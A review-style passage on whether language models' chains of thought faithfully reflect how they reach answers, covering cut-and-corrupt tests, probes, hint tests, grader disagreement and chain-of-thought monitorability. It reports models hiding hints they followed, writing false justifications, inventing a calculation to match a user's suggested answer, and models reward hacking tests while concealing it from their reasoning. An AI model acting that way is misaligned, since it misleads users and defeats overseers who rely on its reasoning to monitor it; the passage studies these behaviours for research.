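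The table shows roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the points where the researchers cut the chain or inserted an error. The last column shows how many percentage points the full chain added to the model's accuracy.

| Questions | Changed after a cut (%) | Changed after an error (%) | Gain from steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44 | 52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26 | 31 | 1.0 |
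| MMLU (academic subjects) | 12 | 21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 12 | 23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 11 | 20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 7 | 15 | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 5 | 11 | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2 | 7 | 0.8 |

When the whole chain was removed, the answer changed more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% on the three sets of science questions. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because the model got 96% of ARC Easy right without any steps, which left few answers for the steps to change.

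An answer can also depend on the steps even when they barely improve accuracy. On LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so they must have made correct answers wrong nearly as often as they fixed wrong ones.

The other two tests checked whether the chain helps in ways a reader would not see. In one, a second model reworded the beginning of each chain, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information, but accuracy stayed about the same. In the other, replacing the chain with dots brought no gain, although some newer models benefit from such filler.

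Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets of questions, writing steps changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, the steps changed fewer answers as the models got larger and as the sums got easier.

These tests measure how much a model's answer depends on its written steps, though Lanham and colleagues describe the result as larger models being less faithful. A large model may not need written steps to add two numbers, and the steps it writes may or may not match what its layers did. The researchers acknowledged that they had no separate way to check.

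### When the answer settles early

Reasoning models write much longer chains, which leaves more room for text that comes after the model has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such text in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its activations. At each point in a chain, they compared the probe's prediction with the answer the model gave when made to answer at that point, and with the answer, if any, that Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the text so far to have reached.

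On MMLU questions, many of which only require recalling a fact, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while Gemini could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

The researchers also measured the difference in how fast the probe and Gemini improved over a chain, where zero means they improved at the same rate. For R1, the figure was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The difference between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations on hard questions too.

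Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were not. In one example, R1 was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

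That could be a performance, but it could also be a check that found nothing wrong. On another question, a similar check changed the answer. R1 had to give the output of a print statement in Python 3, and the probe became 90% confident that R1 would choose the Python 2 output. At step 38, R1 noted the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed.

Even on hard questions, much of R1's text came after its answer had largely settled. When the researchers stopped R1 once the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens.

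R1's expressions of doubt seem to reflect some real uncertainty. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization in 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout, and in 4.5% otherwise. But these moments did not consistently come just before or after a change in the probe's prediction.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, found a similar split between easy and hard problems. They gave smaller models distilled from R1 part of their own chains in 11 languages and asked for the answer. Their score counts correct answers that the text had not yet stated:

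score = ∫ *a*(*r*) × (1 − *g*(*r*)) d*r*, for *r* from 0 to 1

Here *r* is the fraction of the chain given to the model, *a*(*r*) is the model's accuracy, and *g*(*r*) is the share of its correct answers that already appear in that part of the chain. If a model gets 60% of problems right with half a chain, and a quarter of those answers already appear in that half, the value at that point is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

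In English, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.38 on grade-school problems and 0.03 on AIME problems, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 and 0.06. Scores were lower in languages with less training text, such as Swahili.

Liu and colleagues conclude that on the easier problems, the chain mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed, but their results support a weaker claim. With no steps, the largest model solved only about 20% of the grade-school problems in English. Halfway through a chain, the text may contain everything except the last multiplication, so a correct answer at that point may require very little latent reasoning.

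Early settling is also an unreliable sign that a particular chain is unfaithful. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of detecting unfaithful chains on five labeled collections. With Qwen3, the early-answer test had a balanced accuracy of 51–72%, where guessing would score 50%. A language model that judged the text scored 44–67%. The paper's method, which follows activations through the layers as the chain develops, averaged about 75%.

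### Models that repair their own steps

Reasoning models can notice an inserted error and correct it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) measured how often nine open models recover when their chains are damaged. The researchers scrambled a step with random characters, replaced it with a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of an unrelated chain, or inserted a wrong calculation or an invented mathematical fact. They then had the model continue each damaged chain eight times.

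For most models and most kinds of damage, at least five of the eight attempts gave the right answer on nearly every problem. In one example, a paragraph about slavery and the US Constitution interrupted a model's work on a problem about a two-digit number. The model wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that the paragraph was irrelevant, and continued with the problem.

The error test is hard to interpret because a model that uses its steps may find the error, redo the calculation and give the same answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues treated an unchanged answer after an error as a sign that the model was not using its steps.

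The text after the damage helps distinguish the two. In undamaged chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The rate jumped right after the damage and returned to normal within about five sentences, so the models were processing what the researchers had inserted. Recovery also took more text. QwQ-32B's chains grew by 16% after a wrong calculation and by 167% after a Wikipedia paragraph. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after the start of an unrelated chain raised the recovery rate by up to 20 points.

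Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had solved before, so the models could usually redo any lost work. When QwQ-32B continued the damaged chains of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it recovered in 97% of cases. When the small model continued QwQ-32B's damaged chains, it recovered in 67%, about the same as with its own (65%). Recovery therefore depended much more on which model continued the chain than on which had started it. Models might recover less often on problems that they can solve only some of the time.

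Unlike in the 2023 test, rewording the chain lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. It also halved the share of sentences expressing doubt and shortened the chains of seven of the nine models. This is probably because the rewording removed phrases like "let me check", and the models then continued in the same confident style. The four-sentence chains of 2023 probably contained little checking to remove. A reasoning model's answer can therefore depend on the style of the steps as well as their content.

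### Which steps matter?

A reader who wants to know how a model reached its answer has to work out which steps made a difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text makes this clear. For each step, they had a small Qwen3 model continue 50 times from just before it and 50 times from just after it:

importance = chance of the final answer after the step − chance before the step

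In one geometry problem, the model wrote two steps that look equally important from the text alone. In the first, it wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, which had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This step raised that chance from 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42, because it led the model to find a wrong sign.

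Only about 2% of steps changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Language models that read the chains were better than random at picking out these steps, but even the best scored only a ninth to a sixth of the maximum that measurement noise would allow.

Models trained for the task did better, mainly on chains that ended in a wrong answer. Of the steps that the stronger models ranked in the top 0.5%, 55–60% were truly important in those chains, compared with 8–16% in chains that ended in a correct answer. The researchers suggest that the difference is partly because a step that announces a wrong answer is easy to spot.

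People find a similar task just as hard. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people chains that R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for simple math problems. The participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences would change a later one if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

One question was about the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence gave the same distance, but removing it made no difference. The right choice was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. The model could still get the distance from the problem itself, and removing a remark about how to proceed can change the next sentence without changing the solution. The test therefore shows that people are poor at predicting what a model will write next, but it is weaker evidence about whether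 they can follow the mathematics that leads to the answer.

The importance score has a different weakness, because a step can be essential and still score zero. If a model always tracks the five cups correctly when it writes out each row, its chance of success is 100% both before and after each row. Every row therefore scores zero, even though the model would fail without them. Du and colleagues make this point with a logical expression that a model evaluates one part at a time. Models can also write a missing step again, which helps to explain why they recover from damage.

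Du and colleagues also found that, with thinking, 61% of responses had a high chance of success from the first step, compared with 24% without it. They take this to mean that the model has effectively solved more of the problems before it starts. But each chance depends on all the steps the model goes on to write, so the result could equally mean that the model has become more reliable at solving problems in writing.

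The score is more informative when the answer is uncertain at the start. When a model judged who was in the wrong in personal disputes, 58% of its responses contained at least one important step. When the prompt suggested a verdict, only 15% did, probably because the suggestion had already largely determined the answer.

### Steps as working memory

Steps can be essential to an answer without explaining it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the study that tested human readers, compares a model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and before each reset they can add one word to the board. They would write what they need to continue, but they might leave out calculations they had done in their head or use private abbreviations that an observer would misread.

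The paper gives a mathematical example, the Catalan numbers: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on. Each one comes from multiplying pairs of earlier numbers and adding the results:

42 = 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1

A program that writes down each number needs the first five to compute 42, but the list doesn't show a reader the rule. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its notes would then be 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24. The program could use these notes just as well, but a reader would think the numbers were wrong.

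This shows that a useful chain of thought can be incomplete or misleading, but not that language models write in a hidden code. In the TV problem, the model used the altered figure of 20% as written and correctly calculated 6%. If the exact wording of those chains had carried an important code, rewording them should also have lowered accuracy.

The whiteboard analogy also leaves out some of the model's memory. Unlike the person, who has only the words on the board, a transformer can also use internal results it computed at earlier tokens, as DeepSeek V3 did with the numbers it had stored at rows of dots. Someone who read every word correctly would still miss those results.

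Some networks do well even when their steps have nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small networks to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The written steps were a record of A*, a standard search method that repeatedly explores the square with the lowest value of

*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the distance from the start and *h* is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. For some networks, the researchers swapped the records, so that each maze came with the search steps from a different maze and its own correct path. The table shows the percentage of test mazes that each network solved. The unfamiliar mazes were cave-like layouts that none of the networks had trained on.

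| Training mazes | Steps in the training data | Same kind of maze | Unfamiliar mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| No loops | From another maze | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Random walls | From another maze | 89.1 | 95.4 |

Irrelevant steps worked at least as well as correct ones, and far better than none. Reinforcement learning raised the score of the network trained on random walls and correct steps from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions that had a valid search record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

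Steps from another maze can't contain useful results, so the network must have found the path in its layers. It may have used the long row of tokens for extra parallel computation, as it would use dots. It would also have learned to ignore the steps' content. A network trained on correct steps might instead come to rely on them, and then give a wrong answer whenever it made an error in one. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore show that a network can do this task without meaningful steps, but not that a network trained on meaningful steps ignores them.

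The evidence is also narrow. The networks had about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch only on mazes, so they had no experience of ordinary text, where what a sentence means usually affects what comes next. The researchers got broadly similar results when they trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model on the mazes, but that model also had many examples from which to learn that the steps were irrelevant. Without such training, irrelevant steps can lower accuracy. In the 2022 experiment, GPT-3 was less accurate when its worked examples had steps from unrelated problems than when they had no steps.

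### Following the information

Most of these tests need a specific change to the chain or the prompt. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a more general approach. In a faithful response, they argue, information from the prompt (*P*) should reach the answer (*A*) through the chain of thought (*C*), with no shortcut around it. This gives three conditions:

- Sufficiency: *H*(*A* | *C*) is low, so someone who knows the chain has little uncertainty about the answer.
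- Completeness: *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero, so the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the chain is known.
- Necessity: changing *C* changes *A*.

The researchers estimate the last two by calculating how strongly the answer would respond to a tiny change in the internal representation of each token. If 70% of the total response comes from tokens in the chain and 20% from tokens in the prompt, the answer depends mainly on the chain.

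The researchers checked their measures on two models whose answers had changed because of a hint in the prompt. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its chains, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 did so in 54.3%. The measures of sufficiency and of the answer's response to each token correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. Another measure of necessity, which compares the model's answers with and without access to the chain, ranked the two in the wrong order. This is a weak check because a measure has a 50% chance of ranking two models correctly by luck.

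Jia and colleagues trained small models to repair computer code and rewarded them for passing visible tests. The models learned to cheat by storing the expected outputs in a table. After ordinary reinforcement learning, their chains of thought almost never revealed this. When only the tokens in the chain could directly affect the weight updates, the chains revealed the cheating much more often, though the models still cheated.

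A chain can meet all three conditions and still be a poor explanation. A chain consisting only of "The answer is B" determines the answer, leaves nothing for the prompt to add, and would produce a different answer if someone changed the letter. The one-sided argument for the professor's choice can also meet the conditions, because the professor's opinion affects the answer only through the argument. It is still a poor explanation because it never mentions the professor.

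## Do the steps mention what influenced the answer?

Researchers use hint tests to measure how often a chain of thought leaves out an influence like the professor's opinion. They add a cue to the prompt and check whether a model that follows the cue mentions it.

### How a hint test works

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, but this time the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model still answers C, they set the question aside. If it switches to B, they count the response as influenced, and a grader, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought to see whether it acknowledges the professor. Then

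mention rate = influenced responses that acknowledge the hint / all influenced responses

Say the researchers ask 1,000 questions and the model switches to the hinted option on 200. If 72 of those 200 chains of thought mention the hint, the mention rate is 36%.

Some of the 200 switches may have nothing to do with the hint, because models often change their answers when asked twice. To correct for this, researchers can count switches to options the hint did not suggest. With four options, two are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. If the model switches to one of those two on 40 questions, it averages 20 chance switches per option, so about 20 of the 200 switches to the hinted option were probably chance too. The corrected rate is 72/180, or 40%.

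The correction assumes that random changes of answer are spread evenly over the options. That is doubtful when the hint is correct, because a model that got a question wrong once may well get it right on a second try even without the hint.

Most papers call the result a faithfulness score, but it measures only one part of faithfulness. A chain can mention the professor and still be wrong about everything else that led to the answer.

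### Low mention rates in 2023 and 2025

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always A. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the design as sets of similar cases that differ in a biasing feature, which affects the final answer but is never mentioned in the chains of thought. The biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 points, and the models gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers.

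Those models wrote short chains because a prompt asked for them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Some were fairly innocent, such as another person's opinion, an earlier answer presented as the model's own, or a visual mark on one option. Others put the answer in the question's metadata, in the code of an automatic grader, or in a message stating that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system.

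Averaged over all the hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues expected a model to mention hints more often if it learned to rely on its chain of thought. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reinforcement learning on hard mathematics and programming problems, rewarding only correct results. Mention rates rose by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on the other, relative to their starting levels, then leveled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. Since neither rate went above 28%, neither rose by more than about 11 percentage points.

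In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of the prompts, but in most test settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. It often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer. The reward depended only on the final answer, so mentioning the hint did not increase it.

These situations are artificial, as Chen and colleagues acknowledged, because ordinary questions don't come with planted answers. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without writing steps, which later became the main objection to the results.

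### Opposite answers to the same question

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting a bias in the prompt. They asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and then "Is Y bigger than X?" They chose pairs with different values, so the correct answer to exactly one of the two questions was yes.

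One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no 198 times out of 200, reasoning correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no 126 times out of 200. In the paper's example, it switched to a different standard, reasoning that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

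Models make random mistakes, so a single contradiction proves little. Arcuschin and colleagues asked each question ten times and counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other.
- Its answers to all questions of that type, such as which of two books is shorter, leaned toward yes or toward no by at least 5%.
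- The question it did worse on was one where the correct answer went against that lean.

The table shows the percentage of 4,834 pairs that met all three conditions.

| Model | Pairs counted as unfaithful (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25 |
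| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04 |

R1 did better than V3, the model it is built on. Claude did better with thinking than without, but more thinking was not always better. With the smaller budget, Claude more often declined to answer because it lacked information, while with the larger one it sometimes went on to invent reasons for a yes or a no. The difference is only ten pairs (12 against 2), so it could partly be due to chance.

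Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the wording of a question may instead affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts may actually lead to a different answer. Models did often give different facts in the two directions, such as two release dates for the same film. But the researchers could partly predict the lean toward yes or no from the network's activations before the model had written any reasoning. This makes it likely that the lean came first in at least some pairs, but doesn't show which ones.

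They also found a kind of false report in mathematics. On one competition problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned off tried a single example for *n* = 2, found that it failed, and wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upward. Its final answer was correct. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a separate conversation, it judged the step invalid.

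R1 left out the hint 61% of the time in Chen and colleagues' test but had an unfaithful rate of only 0.37% on the ordinary questions here. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 61% is a share of the responses that a hint had changed, while the 0.37% is a share of all question pairs, including the great majority where the model showed no strong bias. In the example with 1,000 questions, a 60% omission rate among 180 influenced responses is 108 questions, or 11% of the total.

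Even after that conversion, the two tests would count different things. A hint test supplies an influence and records whether the model mentions it. Arcuschin and colleagues could detect a bias only if it produced contradictory answers, so they missed biases that changed neither answer or changed both consistently. They also chose fairly obscure subjects with similar values, where a slight bias is more likely to decide the answer, so their figures are not an estimate for everyday questions either.

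### Working backward from a suggested answer

Both kinds of test infer what influenced the model from its answers. In one case in Anthropic's tracing study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers could trace a suggestion's influence on the written steps inside the model. The study also found that the model's explanation of how it adds numbers doesn't match how it actually adds them.

A user asked a model for 5 × cos(23,423), rounded down to a whole number, and mentioned having worked it out by hand as 4. The model wrote that the cosine is 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4, then answered 4. A trace of the model's internal computation showed that it got 0.8 by working backward from the user's 4 to find the number that gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The written steps presented that number as the cosine and didn't mention the user's answer. The cosine is actually about 0.755, so the correct answer was 3.

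This is worse than leaving out a hint, because the chain describes a calculation that did not take place. The false step also came before the answer, whereas the explanation of addition came after it. On a similar problem with a square root the model could work out, the trace matched the written steps, so the model can give a true account of a calculation it is able to do.

The traced prompts show that a model sometimes starts from the suggested answer and writes steps that lead to it, as researchers who use hint tests suspected. There are too few of these prompts to show how common this is.

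### Newer models and different graders

Chen and colleagues' percentages came from two models. Young (2026) ran a similar test in *Lie to Me* on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to that answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were not clearly related to model size.

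The kind of hint made nearly as much difference as the model. The acknowledgment rate in the chains was 79.4% for unauthorized access and 77.7% for the grader's answer key, but only 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer. Young suggests that safety training teaches models to comment on rule-breaking, but that no similar training covers deferring to an expert.

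R1's mention rate was 74.8%, almost double the 39% from 2025. This increase doesn't show that R1 had become more open, because Young's hints were more explicit, and the one about unauthorized access included an instruction to use the information. The grader had also changed, and the version of R1 may have changed too.

The choice of grader alone can make a large difference to the mention rate. Young graded the same chains with a second method, which searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgment. When it found none, three other language models voted. The table shows the mention rates for six of the tested models and for all 12 together.

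| Model | Phrase search, then vote (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All 12 models | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh according to Claude and first according to the other method, although Young writes that the rankings stay stable from one grader to the other. Young's follow-up, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), adds a result of 74.4% from searching for phrases without any vote.

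The graders disagree mainly because they apply different standards. For the professor's opinion, the acknowledgment rate was 53.9% with Claude and 97.3% with the phrase search and vote. Suppose a chain notes that the professor favors B, says it will work through the question anyway, and then argues for B. The phrase search counts that as an acknowledgment, but Claude was instructed to count it only if the chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. The looser standard is enough to tell a reader that a hint was present, but a reader who wants to know why the model chose B needs the stricter one.

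Models can also mention a hint in their thinking but leave it out of the answer the user reads. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the thinking and the final answer separately for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint. The keywords appeared in both places in 32.4% of cases, only in the thinking in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B used them in its thinking 93% of the time but never in its answer. For Qwen3.5-27B, they appeared only in the thinking in just 19.6% of cases.

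The keywords included ordinary words like "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up in thousands of tokens about a science question without referring to the hint. A final answer is also much shorter than the chain of thought, so it leaves out most of the thinking, not just the hint. But these problems can't fully explain a difference as large as 55.4% to 0.5%. Someone who reads only the answer will miss many influences that are visible in the chain of thought.

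### Is an incomplete account a false one?

No chain of thought can mention everything that affected an answer, because a network does many things in parallel and any explanation in ordinary sentences has to select from them. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests fail to distinguish leaving something out from giving a false account.

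The researchers tested three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At least 80% of the chains influenced by a hint did not mention it. They then checked whether those chains mattered to the answer. In one test, they trained the model to forget a single step and checked whether its answer changed. With the smallest Llama model, at least half of the chains that they could test this way contained a step that mattered. They also found that chains that never mention a hint can still carry part of its influence to the answer.

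This is good evidence that such chains affect the answer, but a chain can do that and still omit what influenced the model, as the one-sided argument for the professor's choice does.

They also argue that models would mention the hint if given more room to explain. To test this, they sampled many responses and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* chains mentions the hint. With 16 chains and the professor's opinion as the hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90%, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the metadata or a visual mark, adding chains hardly raised the chance of a mention.

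A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its chains has a 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%, chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, so the 90% is compatible with most chains leaving the hint out. A user normally sees one chain, and with that model would miss the hint 87% of the time. Drawing more samples also doesn't give each chain more room, and lack of room can't explain the omissions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, whose chains were longer when they left out the hint.

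Zaman and Srivastava are still right that an omission alone doesn't prove a chain false. If the reasons a chain gives for B did move the model toward B, the chain is accurate but incomplete. The invented cosine is false whether or not the chain mentions the user's suggestion, yet a mention rate counts both cases as the same failure.

### When the model needs the steps

The strongest objection to the hint tests is that their hints are too easy. A model can copy an answer from the metadata in a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write anything about the hint. If using a hint required calculation, the model might have to write that calculation out.

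Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini models. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) describes the experiment, which used GPQA questions under three conditions. The first condition had no hint and measured how often a model chose a particular wrong answer by chance. In the second, the metadata stated that wrong answer. In the third, the prompt gave a rule for working out the wrong answer, which Gemini could not reliably apply without writing out its reasoning.

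The models often followed the simple hint without mentioning it. They chose the answer the complex hint pointed to about as often as they did with no hint, and when they used the hint's rule, they worked through it in their written steps. Emmons and colleagues distinguish between a chain of thought that justifies an answer the model would have given anyway and one that does the computation needed to reach the answer. They expect the second kind to be much easier to monitor.

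METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a similar result from giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect its use. Detection is a lower standard than a complete and accurate account, but it is the one that matters to someone watching for a particular kind of behavior.

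The reply depends on how hard the influence is to use, not how hard the question is. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not work out the cosine, but it could easily divide 4 by 5. This may also explain why Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. A difficult chemistry question gives a model more reason to rely on a hint but doesn't make the hint harder to copy. A general bias toward answering yes also requires no calculation, so Arcuschin and colleagues' results don't contradict the reply.

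Dhoot repeated the experiment on 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and several Gemini and open models. Each model got 60 questions that it had answered correctly without a hint in at least two of four attempts. This filter matters because a model that doesn't know the answer may pick the hinted option by guessing. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the filter cut the apparent rate of following complex hints roughly in half.

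Every model followed simple hints without mentioning them, and did so more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was about average at mentioning them, while GPT-5.5 followed them moderately often and mentioned them least often.

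The finding of Emmons and colleagues therefore isn't limited to Gemini, but this evidence calls for caution because the models rarely followed complex hints, so there were few cases in which they could have used one without mentioning it. Dhoot notes that the models may have been unable to work out the hints, or may have tended not to use them. Inability seems unlikely when the models could write steps, because nearly all of them could work out every kind of hint in a separate test that allowed steps.

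The grader also required the chain to refer to the supplied answer or rely on it when the hint was simple, but only to show the calculation when the hint was complex. A model that needs written steps can hardly avoid showing the calculation. Since o1, OpenAI has shown users summaries instead of raw chains, so some of GPT-5.5's omissions may have come from the summary.

Dhoot then measured how much each model needed written steps for a given kind of hint:

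need for steps = accuracy with a chain of thought − accuracy with an immediate answer

One kind of hint gave a starting number and a rule to apply several times. For example, the model starts with 3, multiplies by 83, adds 15, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Doing this three times gives 70, then 5, then 42. Dividing 42 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C. Writing out the steps helps because each result depends on the one before it.

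Other hints were easier than they looked. One required finding the remainder when 42,098 × 4,657 is divided by 4. Only the last two digits of each number affect that remainder, so a network that uses this shortcut can ignore the rest. This may be why models did about as well with long numbers as with short ones when they answered immediately. Most of the models needed written steps for these multiplication hints, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. GPT-OSS-120B and OLMo3-32B needed them even for simple logic puzzles that almost all the others could solve without them.

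Models mostly mentioned the hints they followed, even those they could work out immediately, which suggests that needing the steps is not the only reason they write about a hint. For every combination of model and hint, the chain failed to mention less than 30% of followed hints, and this share had little or no relationship to how much the model needed the steps. Dhoot thinks that models may have picked up a habit of writing out their reasoning during training, and warns that the habit could disappear if developers trained models in ways that rewarded escaping a monitor.

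A chain of thought may reveal an influence because the model could not have used it without writing it down, or because the model tends to write such things down. The first reason is more dependable, but it covers fewer cases as models learn to do more in a single pass. Developers have some control over how easy a model is to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. It also found that a smaller model that reasons more can match a larger one that reasons less and be easier to monitor, though it takes more computation to run.

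## What happens when a model is built to reason without words?

Researchers have built models that can send results from the top layers back to the bottom without writing a token, which they can use to test the computation claim directly. If written steps help because they let a network reuse its own results, a model that can reuse them without writing should get most of the same benefit.

### Feeding the last layer back to the first

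When a standard model picks its next token, it reduces the hundreds or thousands of numbers from its last layer to a single word or part of a word, discarding most of what the layer computed. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) removed this step in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. In their method, Coconut, the model reads the question and a marker that switches it to latent mode. It then uses the numbers from its last layer as its next input, in place of the numbers for a written token. After a fixed number of these passes, usually six, a second marker switches the model back to ordinary text and it writes its answer. The researchers call each list of numbers fed back this way a continuous thought.

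Training starts with ordinary worked solutions. The researchers then replace the first step of every solution with one or two continuous thoughts and train the model to continue from there. Next they replace the second step, and so on until only the answer is left in words. Each thought only has to help the model predict the text that follows, so it doesn't have to match the step it replaces.

The main tests used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on GSM8K and two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. In a typical puzzle, Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus and every brimpus is a lempus, and the model has to work out whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. ProsQA has more chains of facts that don't lead to the answer than ProntoQA does. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

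| Version of GPT-2 | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Written steps | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Gradual training, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Gradual training, nothing instead of thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Thoughts without gradual training | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

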